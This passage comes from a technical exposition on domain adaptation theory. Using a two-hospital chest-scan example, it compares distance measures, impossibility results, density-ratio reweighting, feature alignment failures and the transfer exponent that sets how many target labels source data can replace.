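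The hospital could estimate λ from target labels, but it would need many of them. Feng and Tian give the error in the estimate as about √(v/n_T) when target labels are scarcer than source labels, which is also the excess error from training on the target labels alone. If the hospital has enough target labels to estimate λ to within 0.05, it can therefore train a classifier within about 0.05 of the best without any source data. Ben-David and colleagues make the same point without a formula, and they leave λ out of their calculations for the review experiment because one classifier probably works for every product.

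A few hundred target labels can give an upper limit on λ, because the source and target errors of any one classifier add up to at least λ. But the hospital could use the same labels to measure the source-trained network's target error directly, and then it would no longer need the bound.

Some bounds have no λ because their distance already includes the labels. The Y-discrepancy, which *Help Me Help You* (2024) compares with other measures, is the largest difference between R_S(h) and R_T(h) over all h in H. The target error is at most the source error plus this difference. *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Zhang and Ye, 2013) uses a distance between the joint distributions of scans and labels. Both distances account for conditional shift, but estimating either one requires target labels.

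Another approach makes the distance smaller by including only classifiers close to the best one. But *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) points out that nobody can estimate such local distances in standard domain adaptation. The problem is common, since 16 of the 24 groups of bounds in a table by Redko and colleagues contain a term that can't be estimated from the available data.

### Other distances

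Total variation is the largest difference in probability over any set of scans. It bounds target error much as D does, but does not depend on which mistakes a classifier could make. It is practically impossible to estimate for images. Two samples of scans almost never share an identical image, so the set of all scans in the first sample contains none of the second. The measured total variation is therefore at its maximum even if both samples come from the same hospital, as *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) explains. More scans do not help, because a consistent estimate requires extra assumptions about the distributions, according to *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009).

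MMD, the distance between average feature vectors in a kernel space, takes much less data to estimate. *Distributionally Robust Domain Adaptation* (Awad and Atia, 2022) uses a bound which implies that, for a kernel with values of at most 1, the average feature vector of 20,000 scans is within 0.024 of the true average with 95% probability. The bound does not depend on the number of pixels. However, MMD is hard to convert into error. If the network's loss is a function in the kernel space, the difference between source and target loss is at most the MMD times the norm of that function. For a deep network, that norm is unknown, and the loss may not be in the space.

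The dimension can also affect the size of the MMD itself. Sriperumbudur and colleagues give an exact formula for two bell-shaped distributions whose means differ by 1 in every coordinate. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the MMD is 0.29 in one dimension but only 0.0004 in twenty, even though the distributions are further apart. Detecting a difference that small would take millions of samples. If the kernel's width instead matches the typical distance between points, which is about 9 in twenty dimensions, the formula gives 0.37. An MMD near zero may therefore mean only that the kernel is too narrow.

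The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single score, it can be estimated by sorting two samples of equal size and averaging the absolute differences between paired values. In d dimensions, for d above 2, the estimation error shrinks only as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples. With the constant set to 1, an error of 0.1 takes 10,000 scans in 4 dimensions and 10²⁰ in 20. *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* (2019) proves that, up to logarithmic factors, no method has a better worst-case rate. To convert the distance into error, the hospital also needs a bound on how quickly the loss changes with the input, and the known bounds for deep networks are enormous. The result also depends on how the distance between two scans is measured, and pixel distances may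 have little to do with the differences that matter for diagnosis.

The density ratio is how many times more common a given scan is at the target than at the source. If it never exceeds B and the labelling rule is the same in both domains, target error is at most B times source error. With B = 4, reducing source error from 5% to 1% lowers the bound on target error from 20% to 4%. Source labels can reduce the whole bound here because the distance multiplies the source error instead of adding to it. The bound applies only under covariate shift, since the ratio does not depend on the labels and so cannot reflect a change in the labelling rule.

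Density ratios can also correct for the shift, because weighting each source scan by its ratio makes the weighted source error match the target error on average. A domain classifier trained on equal numbers of source and target scans can supply the weights. If it correctly gives a scan an 80% chance of coming from the target, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Awad and Atia also describe kernel mean matching, which chooses weights that bring the two domains' average feature vectors together. Large weights reduce the effective sample size. In Awad and Atia's bound, 100,000 source scans with weights of up to 4 count as 100,000/16 = 6,250 unweighted ones. Summaries of the ratio are also hard to estimate. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio, Sriperumbudur and colleagues cite an estimator that can converge arbitrarily slowly.

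These measures behave very differently when the domains have no inputs in common. Suppose the first hospital rounds its scores to even thousandths and the second to odd thousandths, with both sets spread evenly from 0 to 1. The hospitals share no scores, although the difference is trivial. In a second example, the domains also share no scores, but all source scores are close to 0.2 and all target scores are close to 0.9.

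| Measure | Even and odd thousandths | Scores near 0.2 and near 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 1 | 1 |
| D/2, for cut-offs | 0.002 | 1 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 0.1 | 0.0014 | 1.41 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.001 | 0.7 |
| Largest density ratio | infinite | infinite |

Total variation and the density ratio do not distinguish the harmless case from the serious one. The other three do, but D and MMD then stop growing, so only the Wasserstein distance would change noticeably if the target scores moved from 0.9 to 0.7. Reweighting the source scans can't make up for a gap in their coverage. Mansour and colleagues show that if one of the sets used to compute D contains 15% of target scans and no source scans, D/2 stays at 0.15 or more under any weights.

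### When transfer is easier in one direction

Total variation, D, discrepancy, MMD and the Wasserstein distance are symmetric, so they give the same value whichever distribution is the source. Transfer often isn't symmetric. Suppose a general hospital sees patients of all ages, a quarter of them over 60, and a geriatric hospital sees only patients over 60 who are otherwise similar. Total variation is 0.75 in both directions. The density ratio is at most 4 if the general hospital is the source, but infinite if the geriatric hospital is, because the geriatric hospital has no data on younger patients.

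Even the density ratio can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the perfect cut-off is 0.5 at both hospitals, source scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and target scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. D/2 is 0.80, and the density ratio is infinite because the source has no scores below 0.4 or above 0.6. But around the cut-off, source scores are five times as dense as target scores. A learned cut-off of 0.51 therefore misclassifies 5% of source scans and only 1% of target scans, whereas the bound with D allows a target error of 85%.

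*On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) calls such cases "super-transfer", because source labels locate the cut-off faster than target labels do. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) finds traditional measures "pessimistically large" in many situations where transfer works. Both papers instead use the transfer exponent, which depends on how target error falls as source error falls and can change when source and target are swapped.

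### Choosing a measure

The choice of distance measure depends on how the hospital will use the result. For any measure based on unlabelled scans, the clearest warning is a small distance but a high error on a few labelled target scans, which suggests conditional shift.

| Purpose | Measure | Signs that it is misleading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking several possible sources, with the features fixed | Domain-classifier distance | It is near 2 for every source, or rises sharply with a larger domain classifier |
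| Penalising differences between features during training | MMD | It changes greatly with the kernel's width, or is near zero while a domain classifier still separates the features |
| Comparing one score across hospitals | D computed over intervals, or the Wasserstein distance | The difference comes from scores far from any plausible cut-off |
| Comparing a few numerical features when the domains barely overlap | Wasserstein distance | Rescaling one feature changes the ranking of sources |
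| Correcting for covariate shift when the source covers the target | Density ratio | A few source scans carry most of the weight, or many target scans have no similar source scan |
| Checking whether the labelling rule has changed | Error on labelled target scans | The sample is too small, or is not a random sample of the target's scans |
| Proving theorems | Total variation | Someone reports a value measured from raw images |

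## When no target labels are needed, and when they cannot be avoided

Comparing unlabelled scans from two hospitals can show how much the scans differ, but not whether the hospitals' radiologists would give the same scan the same label. A hospital that collects no target labels therefore has to assume something about them, and the two-worlds argument shows how much depends on that assumption.

Suppose two rules could describe the second hospital's labels, and they disagree on every scan there. The first hospital's labelled scans and the second hospital's unlabelled scans are the same under both rules, so a learning method produces the same classifier either way. If that classifier is wrong on 30% of target scans under one rule, it is wrong on 70% under the other. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. More of either kind of scan would not help, because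 the extra data would also be the same under both rules. Redko and colleagues give a formal version of this result, in which for any method and any amount of source data and unlabelled target data, some labelling gives at least a 50% chance of a target error of 50% or more.

This can happen even if one labelling rule covers both hospitals and the divergence D is tiny. For the hospitals that round their scores to even and odd thousandths, D is only 0.004 with cut-offs. If every even score means "clear" and every odd score means "pneumonia", a cut-off that fits the source labels flags nothing and misses every case at the second hospital. This can also happen if λ is small and D is large. If both are small, the bound from the previous section guarantees that ordinary training on the source gives a low target error.

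When the two rules disagree on only part of the target, the unavoidable error is smaller. In the earlier faint-shadow example, the two scenarios differ on 20% of scans, so any method gets at least 10% of scans wrong in one of them.

The argument proves that at least one target label is needed, and one may be enough. If the two worlds disagree on every target scan, a single label shows which world is real. In the faint-shadow example, the label must be on a scan with such a shadow, and a random sample of 20 scans has a 99% chance of including one. Real hospitals can differ in more than two ways, so they need more labels.

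Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case analyses put too much weight on rare, hard cases. They give every combination of source, target and labelling rule a prior probability and study the average target error. The best method then gives each target scan the label that is most probable given the data. If the two worlds are equally probable, its average error is 50%. If the favourable world has probability 95%, its average error is 5%, because there is a 5% chance that it mislabels every scan. The 95% has to come from knowledge about the hospitals, because both worlds would produce the same data, so the data can't change it.

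### When source labels are enough

The clearest case where no target labels are needed is covariate shift with a target-to-source density ratio of at most B. Target error is then at most B times source error, so a source error of ε/B guarantees a target error of at most ε. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, about B times as many source labels can replace the target labels.

With B = 4, ε and δ at 0.05 and the unknown constants set to 1, a cut-off needs about 320 source labels instead of 80 target labels. A final layer with 1,025 parameters needs about 82,000 source labels instead of 21,000 target labels. The first hospital has 100,000 labels, so by this estimate the second hospital needs none to train a final layer. Training the whole network would take more than 300 million source labels.

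The guarantee is much weaker when no classifier is perfect. If the best one errs on 10% of source scans and B is 4, the bound on target error is 40%, however many source labels there are. Reweighting the source scans by their density ratios can help, but only if the labelling rule is the same for source and target. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves this with pairs of problems that have identical training data, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one problem and ruins it in the other.

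In one such pair, source scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only scans that score between 0.85 and 0.95 show pneumonia. Scans above 0.95 are clear, perhaps because the network gives high scores to scans with pacemakers. The best source cut-off is 0.85, which wrongly flags the top 5% of scans. At the second hospital, all scores lie between 0.95 and 1, so B is 20. If those scans are also clear, the cut-off is wrong on all of them, which is 20 times the source error. Reweighting gives no weight to source scans below 0.95, so it moves the cut-off to 1 and makes no target errors. Now suppose radiologists at the second hospital label all these scans as pneumonia. The training data have not changed, so reweighting still moves the cut-off to 1, which is now wrong on every scan, while the original cut-off is right on all of them.

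### What reweighting has to estimate

A hospital rarely knows the density ratio, so it has to estimate it from unlabelled scans. Wang and colleagues do this with ReLU networks. They split the source data into two parts and use one part, together with the unlabelled target data, to train a network v that minimises

½ × (average of v² over source examples) − (average of v over target examples).

One network estimates the density ratio, target density divided by source density, from unlabelled target inputs and part of the source data. An input with source density p and target density q adds ½pv² − qv to the network's expected loss, where v is the network's output at that input. This term is smallest when v = q/p. A second network then learns from the labelled examples in the rest of the source data, each weighted by v. It reaches the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, without any target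 labels.

Besides an unchanged labelling rule, the proof assumes that every kind of target input also occurs at the source, that the density ratio is bounded or at least rarely very large, and that both the ratio and the function that predicts the label are smooth. The rate still depends on the number of input variables. With 20 variables and a smoothness of 2, reaching an error of 0.01 again takes about 10¹² labels, this time from the source.

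A doubly robust estimator is less sensitive to mistakes in the density ratio. The one that Lee and Ma analyse also uses a pilot model f₀, which can come from ordinary training on the source labels. With r as the estimated density ratio and y as the label, the final model f minimises the sum of two averages:

- over target scans, (f₀ − f)²
- over source scans, r × [(y − f)² − (f₀ − f)²]

The target average treats the pilot's predictions as labels, and the source average uses real labels to correct the pilot's mistakes. If r is exact, the two terms with (f₀ − f)² cancel on average, leaving ordinary reweighting. If the pilot is exact, the term in square brackets averages to the label noise, which does not depend on f, so wrong weights do no harm.

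Lee and Ma's bound on the excess error therefore contains the product of the two estimation errors, whereas the bound for plain reweighting contains only the error of r. If both errors equal n^(−1/4), each is 0.1 at n = 10,000, and their product is 0.01. Both errors are averaged over source scans, so the pilot does not have to be accurate on the target.

For networks with bounded weights, the bound's other terms shrink as 1/√n_S and 1/√N_T. Their constants contain the product of the layers' norms, as in the norm-based bounds for a single domain. For a network with 4 layers, a norm of 10 in each layer and inputs of length at most 1, the bound guarantees nothing until N_T reaches about 66 billion. Lee and Ma also assume that the network can represent the true function.

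For whole scans, lack of overlap is the bigger obstacle. Zech and colleagues' network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of scans. It therefore assigned nearly all of Mount Sinai's scans to Mount Sinai, but only about 0.1% of NIH's, so B is at least about 1,000. With B at 1,000, 100,000 source labels are about as useful as 100 target labels. A moderate B is more plausible when the inputs are a few features, such as a patient's age and the network's score.

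### How many unlabelled scans it takes

Sometimes no number of source labels can make up for a lack of unlabelled target scans. Redko and colleagues give an example with a single measurement that equals −1, 0 or 1, each in a third of source scans. The scans at −1 and 1 show pneumonia. At the second hospital, the measurement takes only two values, 0 and one of the others. For either pair, a cut-off that flags everything on one side can be perfect, but no single cut-off is perfect for both. The hospital's pair can't be determined from the source labels, but it can be from a few unlabelled target scans.

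In other cases, a few unlabelled scans are nowhere near enough. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), prove this under conditions that seem ideal. The class H has just two classifiers, one that flags every scan and one that flags none, and one of them is perfect at the target. D is zero, and no scan is more than twice as common at the target as at the source. Without target labels, a method still needs

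n_S + N_T ≥ √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × |X|),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, |X| is 2¹⁰⁰, so with ε and δ at 0.05 the method needs about 10¹⁵ examples. A single target label would be enough.

The square root comes from the birthday problem. Suppose that half of all possible images show pneumonia, in no recognisable pattern, and that every image is equally common at the source. The target contains either only images with pneumonia or only images without it. To find out which, a method needs an image that appears in both the labelled source sample and the target sample. A shared image is unlikely until the samples approach √|X| in size.

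Real labels follow patterns, but assuming that similar inputs have the same label does not greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose each input consists of features between 0 and 1, and inputs with different labels are at least a third apart. The lower bound is then about 900 examples for 10 features, 940,000 for 20 and 10¹⁵ for 50.

Most of these examples can be unlabelled target scans, which are easy to get. Ben-David and Urner's method divides the input space into small boxes, discards each labelled source scan whose box contains no target scan, and trains on the rest. The number of source labels it needs is of the usual order, Bv/ε up to logarithmic factors, but the number of target scans it needs grows with the number of boxes. If all scans within 0.1 of each other share a label, four features already give 160,000 boxes. With ε and δ at 0.05, the theorem requires more than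 60 million unlabelled target scans, but the second hospital has 20,000.

### When only the disease rate changes

Unlabelled scans are far more useful if pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals and only its frequency differs. Suppose that at the first hospital the network flags 90% of scans with pneumonia and 20% of those without. If a fraction π of the second hospital's scans show pneumonia, the network flags 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) of them. If it flags 44%, π is about 34%. The second hospital can then reweight the source scans to match that rate without any target labels.

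*On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2022) explains when this kind of correction is possible. The paper covers models whose form is known except for some parameters. If the label causes the features, as pneumonia causes shadows, unlabelled target data help. When only the disease rate differs, the excess loss falls roughly as 1/N_T + k/(n_S + N_T), where k is the number of possible labels. If the features cause the label, unlabelled target data do not help. Source data then help only if the labelling rule is unchanged, in which case the excess loss falls as 1/n_S. A chest scan can fit either description, because pneumonia causes the shadow but the radiologist's reading of the shadow determines the recorded label.

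In theory, unlabelled target data can be enough even if the appearance of the disease has changed as well. But as Wu and colleagues point out, such data may separate the groups without showing which is which. The hospital might find that its scans form two clusters but not know which one is pneumonia. The scans fit either possibility, and a label or two from each cluster would show which is correct.

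### Why aligned features can fail

Domain alignment is meant to create the overlap that raw scans lack. It lowers the feature distance D and the source error, but it can raise λ, which nobody can compute without target labels. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which D and the source error are both zero but the target error is 100%.

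In the example, each scan is a single number. Source values are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target values between 1 and 2. Scans with values between −0.5 and 1.5 show pneumonia and the rest are clear, so one interval classifies scans from both hospitals perfectly. To align the hospitals, the network adds 1 to each source value and subtracts 1 from each target value.

| Hospital | Original value | Aligned feature | Correct label |
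| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | −0.75 | 0.25 | Clear |
| Source | −0.25 | 0.75 | Pneumonia |
| Target | 1.25 | 0.25 | Pneumonia |
| Target | 1.75 | 0.75 | Clear |

Both sets of features are now spread evenly from 0 to 1, so every measure of distance between them is zero. But scans with a feature value above 0.5 show pneumonia at the source hospital, while those below 0.5 show it at the target hospital. Any prediction for a given feature value is right at one hospital and wrong at the other, so the two error rates add up to 1, and alignment has raised λ from 0 to 1. A classifier with no source errors is therefore wrong on every target scan.

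A different alignment would have worked, in which the network maps each target value x to 2 − x. The features are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and patients with feature values above 0.5 have pneumonia at both hospitals. Source error and feature distance are zero under both alignments, so training to minimize them does not favor the good one over the bad one. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) concludes that, in general, adaptation without overlap is impossible unless some other assumption holds.

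Alignment can also do harm when ordinary source training already works on the target. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes one such case, in which alignment does worse than random guessing.

Different disease rates are a more common cause of failure. A perfectly aligned network flags the same share of scans at both hospitals, so with pneumonia rates of 1.2% at NIH and 34.2% at Mount Sinai, its error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 33%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound that also covers partly aligned features, but it gives only 8% for perfect alignment at these rates.

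Zhao and colleagues also trained Ganin and colleagues' adversarial network to transfer between three collections of digit images whose digit frequencies differ. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. Someone without target labels would have seen only the rise in source accuracy and would not have known when to stop training.

### A convergence result and its main assumption

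Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, nevertheless prove that an alignment method converges without target labels. It first trains features on the pooled unlabelled scans from both hospitals. Contrastive learning pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same scan and pushes apart those of different scans, while an adversarial domain classifier aligns the hospitals. The method then freezes the features and trains a classifier on the source labels. With enough unlabelled data, the excess loss falls as

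n_S^(−β/(2β + d)),

up to logarithms, where β is the smoothness and d is the number of features. The number of pixels does not appear in this rate.

The result is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' example because Jiao and colleagues assume that each feature value has the same frequency and the same label probabilities at both hospitals. In the example, the frequencies match but the label probabilities differ at every feature value. A feature of 0.25, for instance, means "clear" at the source and "pneumonia" at the target. The assumption rules out this mismatch, which is what makes alignment risky, but unlabelled scans cannot confirm that the assumption holds. The proof also assumes that features with nearly the best possible training loss are close to the ideal features.

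The number of unlabelled scans needed does depend on the number of pixels, p. To reach the stated rate, the theorem requires at least n_S^(2(β + p + d + 2)/(2β + d)) unlabelled scans. For scans of 224 by 224 pixels, 10 features and a smoothness of 2, the exponent is 7,170. Even with 10 source labels, the theorem would require 10⁷¹⁷⁰ unlabelled scans, so it can't be used to plan a dataset.

The experiments are better evidence that the method can work. Office-31 is a collection of photographs of office objects from three sources. When training started from scratch, the method beat the others built on the same type of network in four of the six transfers between these sources, but identifying those four required target labels.

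### Deciding whether zero labels is defensible

The second hospital can work through these questions before it decides to train without target labels:

1. Do both hospitals define and assign the label in the same way? Unlabelled scans cannot answer this, but labelling instructions, reference tests and the radiologists themselves might. If nobody knows, the hospital should collect labels.
2. Does the source include scans similar to nearly all target scans, judged by the features that the classifier uses? If 10% of target scans have no counterpart, the two-worlds argument applies to them, and no method can guarantee an error below 5%.
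3. Is n_S divided by B still large enough for the model? With 100,000 source labels and a B of 20, the equivalent of 5,000 remains. That is plenty for a cut-off, but too few for the worst-case guarantee on a final layer.
4. Is the source error low? Under covariate shift, the bound on target error is B times whatever source error remains.
5. Does the disease rate differ? If the disease looks the same at both hospitals, unlabelled scans are enough to estimate the new rate and correct for it. Full alignment would make matters worse.
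6. If the network aligns features, is there a reason to think that each feature value means the same thing at both hospitals? Low source error and a small feature distance are not evidence of this.
7. How much harm would a badly wrong network do? Training may need no target labels, but checking the result does. If the network makes no mistakes on 59 randomly chosen target scans, its error is below 5% with 95% confidence. Skipping even that check makes sense only if mistakes are cheap, for instance because a radiologist reads every scan anyway.

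## How many target labels a source dataset can replace

Once the second hospital has some labels of its own, the number of additional labels that the first hospital's 100,000 can replace depends mainly on how quickly error at the second hospital falls as error at the first falls, and on whether the same classifier is best at both.

### The transfer exponent

Source labels help a method find a classifier with low excess error at the source. Hanneke and Kpotufe, in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, measure how much that helps at the target. Let E_S(h) and E_T(h) be the excess errors of a classifier h at the source and the target. The transfer exponent is the smallest ρ for which some constant C satisfies

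E_T(h)^ρ ≤ C × E_S(h) for every h in H.

If C = 1 and the source excess error is 0.01, the target excess error is at most 0.01 for ρ = 1, 0.1 for ρ = 2 and 0.32 for ρ = 4. If some classifier achieves the lowest error on the source but not on the target, ρ is infinite.

The result also depends on label noise, described by a number β between 0 and 1. If a classifier has excess error e, the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the best classifier must be at most a constant times e^β. This condition always holds when β = 0, while β = 1 means that a classifier nearly as accurate as the best one must also make nearly the same predictions. In a single domain, the best guaranteed excess error is about (v/n)^(1/(2 − β)), which is v/n for clean labels (β = 1) and √(v/n) in the worst case (β = 0).

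Now suppose that the classifier in H that is best at the source is also best at the target. The lowest excess error that any method can guarantee from both datasets is then, up to logarithms, the smaller of

(v/n_S)^(1/((2 − β_S)ρ)) and (v/n_T)^(1/(2 − β_T)).

The first term is the single-domain result for the source, raised to the power 1/ρ, and the second is the single-domain result for the target. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove a matching lower bound for ρ ≥ 1 and v ≥ 9. For any method, there is a source and target on which its error exceeds a constant times this value with probability at least 2%. The matching bounds prove that source labels can replace target labels.

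Each term contains only one of the sample sizes. If the hospital knew which dataset was better, it could discard the other and lose only a constant factor. If the source data are worth m target labels, the two datasets together are worth about m + n_T, which is at most twice the larger of the two. Doubling a sample at best halves the excess error. This doesn't change the rate, but a factor of two still matters to a hospital that pays for its labels.

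### Source labels converted into target labels

If the noise is the same in both domains, setting the two terms equal gives the number of target labels that n_S source labels can replace, also called the effective sample size:

v × (n_S/v)^(1/ρ).

With the unknown constants set to 1, this gives:

| Model | Source labels | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A class with v = 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
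| One cut-off, v = 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 320 | 18 |
| A final layer, v = 1,025 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 3,200 |

When ρ is large, more source data soon adds little. At ρ = 4, doubling the effective sample size takes 16 times as many source labels. For a whole network with v in the millions, 100,000 source labels are too few for the formula to guarantee anything, whatever ρ is.

If the source and target labels are not equally noisy, the exponent 1/ρ becomes (2 − β_T)/((2 − β_S)ρ). With v = 100, ρ = 2 and a million source labels, the source dataset can replace 10,000 target labels when the noise is equal. It can replace a million if the source labels are clean and the target labels are very noisy, but only 1,000 if the source labels are very noisy and the target labels are clean.

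### What makes transfer easy or hard

When the classifier is a cut-off on a score, ρ depends on how densely the source covers scores near the best cut-off, and much less on how similar the domains are overall. Hanneke and Kpotufe give an example in which source scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and target scores from 0 to 1. The perfect cut-off is 0.5 in both domains, so a learned cut-off of 0.6 misclassifies 10% of target scores and 5% of source scores. The target error is at most twice the source error for any cut-off, so ρ = 1 with C = 2, and a source label is about half as useful as a target label.

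The classifier-based divergence D is nevertheless large. Cut-offs at 0 and 1 disagree on every target score but only half of the source scores, so D/2 is 0.50. The bound based on D therefore allows a target error of 50% even with unlimited source labels, but the actual error falls to zero as fast as it would with target labels.

Transfer is harder if the source has few borderline cases, perhaps because the first hospital left doubtful scans out of its archive. Suppose target scores are spread evenly, but the density of source scores is proportional to their distance from the perfect cut-off, where it reaches zero. A cut-off misplaced by a small distance t then misclassifies about t of the target scans but only about t² of the source scans, so ρ = 2.

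If the two hospitals swap roles, ρ is 1/2. An exponent below 1 is called super-transfer. Source labels are then more useful than target labels because more of them lie close to the cut-off. For a single cut-off with ρ = 1/2 and clean labels, 1,000 source labels can replace a million target labels. Source labels can also be more useful because they are less noisy, as when the source is a controlled laboratory and the target is everyday practice.

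The domains do not need to share any inputs. Suppose the second hospital's software doubles every feature. A linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin gives the same answer before and after the doubling, so ρ is 1 for such classifiers even if the density ratio is infinite.

### When both datasets together beat the better one

The result that one dataset is enough applies to the worst case among all pairs of domains with a given ρ. For some pairs, training on both datasets works far better than training on either alone. *Help Me Help You* calls this the strong transfer regime and gives spurious features as an example.

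Suppose the first hospital X-rays all its pneumonia patients with a portable scanner, which leaves a mark on the image. A network can then reach the same source error by recognising the mark or by recognising the disease. The second hospital uses portable scanners for everyone, and the mark-based network is wrong on 25% of the scans there. The source labels narrow the class to these two networks but can't distinguish between them, so ρ is infinite. If the disease-based network is perfect, 11 random labelled target scans have a 96% chance of including one that the mark-based network gets wrong, which is enough to rule it out, but 11 would be far too few to train a network without the source data.

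*Help Me Help You* proves that with a convex loss and a convex class of models, as in linear regression with squared error, its general guarantee for using both datasets is never better than the guarantee for the better dataset alone. The paper's general measure of relatedness is the largest target excess error among classifiers with low source error and low target error. The transfer exponent leaves out the second condition, so it does not reflect the value of a few target labels that rule out bad classifiers.

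Two datasets can also complement each other by covering different inputs. *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation* (Zhou and Yang, 2025) studies how to predict a numerical outcome from one input under covariate shift. In one of its cases, target inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the source density is proportional to x³, so the source has almost no examples near 0. With a smoothness of 1 and the constants set to 1, a million source examples alone give a squared error of 0.001, as do about 32,000 target examples alone. Using both sets reduces the error to about 0.0003, and matching that without the source would take about 180,000 target examples. The error falls because the target examples fill the gap near 0 while the source gives precise estimates elsewhere.

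With a million source examples, this gain appears when n_T is between about 1,000 and a million. Smaller target sets add little to the source data, and the source data adds little to larger ones. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression* (2024) finds a similar gain under conditional shift when the source and target functions differ in smoothness but are otherwise close.

### When the best classifiers differ

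If the best source classifier has excess error g on the target, the guarantee from source data becomes g + (v/n_S)^(1/((2 − β_S)ρ)), where ρ now describes how fast a classifier's target error approaches that of the best source classifier. More source labels shrink only the second term. Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023) prove in *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* that no method can avoid the added g in the worst case.

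This limits how many target labels the source can replace. Once the second hospital has enough labels to reach an excess error of g on its own, source data can improve its guarantee by at most a constant factor. In the earlier example, the two hospitals' radiologists gave opposite labels to the 20% of scans with a faint shadow, so g is about 0.20. With v = 100, the second hospital can reach that error using only target labels, with about 500 if they are clean and 2,500 if they are noisy. The source is therefore worth at most that many target labels, however many scans it contains.

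Source data can replace more target labels if the two labelling rules differ in a simple way. Reeve, Cannings and Samworth (2021), in *Adaptive transfer learning*, use the example of a breast cancer register. The source lists a woman as at risk only if she had a mammogram and it showed a risk. The target label is whether she is at risk, whether or not she was tested. Suppose 30% of women at risk had a test, whatever their other characteristics. The source probability is then 0.3 times the target probability, so a target probability of 0.5 corresponds to a source probability of 0.15. The source data show how women rank by risk, and a few target labels are enough to find the new cut-off.

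The theorem of Reeve and colleagues gives the error for this kind of problem. With four features, the paper's smoothness, noise and tail parameters all equal to 1, and the constants and logarithms left out, it has two parts:

- Learning the source probabilities contributes (φ²n_S)^(−2/7), where φ is the slope that links the two probabilities, here 0.3.
- Finding the cut-offs contributes (L/n_T)^(2/3), where L is the number of groups of women that need their own cut-off.

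With a million source labels, 1,000 target labels and a single group, the total error is 0.038 + 0.010 = 0.048. Training on the 1,000 target labels alone gives 0.14, and reaching 0.048 that way would take about 40,000 target labels. With 50 groups, for instance because testing rates vary by region and income, finding the cut-offs alone contributes 0.14, so the source labels no longer give an advantage. If the link between the probabilities holds only approximately, there is a further error that more data cannot remove.

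### Noisier labels and thinner coverage

Conditional shift can leave the correct answer unchanged. Suppose crowd workers label the source scans and experts label the target scans. On every scan, the crowd workers are right more often than not, but less often than the experts. Cai and Wei (2019) analyse this case in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*. They assume both domains have nearly the same inputs, and that the more probable label for each input is the same in both.

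Their relative signal exponent, γ, compares how far the label probabilities are from one half. If the target probability is one half plus or minus t, the source probability must differ from one half, in the same direction, by at least a constant times t^γ. Take γ = 2 and a constant of 1. If experts call a scan pneumonia 60% of the time, the crowd may do so only 51% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. With d features and smoothness s (at most 1), n_S source labels are worth

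n_S^((2s + d)/(2γs + d))

target labels. For s = 1, d = 4 and γ = 2, the exponent is 6/8, so a million source labels are worth about 32,000 target labels. If γ is below 1, the source labels are the more reliable ones. At γ = 1/2, a million of them are worth about 16 million target labels.

The exponent gets closer to 1 as the number of features d grows. With d = 20 and γ = 2, a million source labels can replace about 320,000 target labels. In high dimensions the main difficulty is finding labelled examples close to each new scan, and examples with noisy labels are as close as those with clean ones. But with more features, labels of both kinds reduce the error much more slowly.

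*Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) covers the opposite case, in which the labelling rule is the same but the source covers the target thinly. In one example, target scans vary in d directions and source scans vary in those and k more, so few source scans lie close to any given target scan. In that example, n_S source labels are worth n_S^((2s + d)/(2s + d + k)) target labels. For s = 1, d = 4 and k = 2, a million source labels are again worth about 32,000 target labels.

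Their lower bound holds even for a method that knows both input distributions exactly, so unlabelled scans don't improve the rate. The same scans fit many labelling rules, as in the two-worlds argument.

Unlabelled target scans can still help determine which ones to label. Kpotufe and Martinet give a procedure that finds each target scan's 2k nearest neighbours among all the scans, and requests a label for the target scan only if fewer than k of those neighbours are already labelled (k now sets the number of neighbours). With four target directions, two extra source directions and a million source labels, the procedure probably requests no labels when the budget is below about 10,000 labels, up to a constant. A budget that small would not improve the rate even if it were used.

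### Learning without knowing ρ

Nobody knows ρ in advance, and estimating it is impractical. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that a method can nevertheless reach the best rate, up to logarithms:

1. Find the classifier with the lowest error on the source labels.
2. Keep every classifier in H whose source error is higher by no more than chance could explain.
3. From these, choose the one with the lowest error on the target labels.

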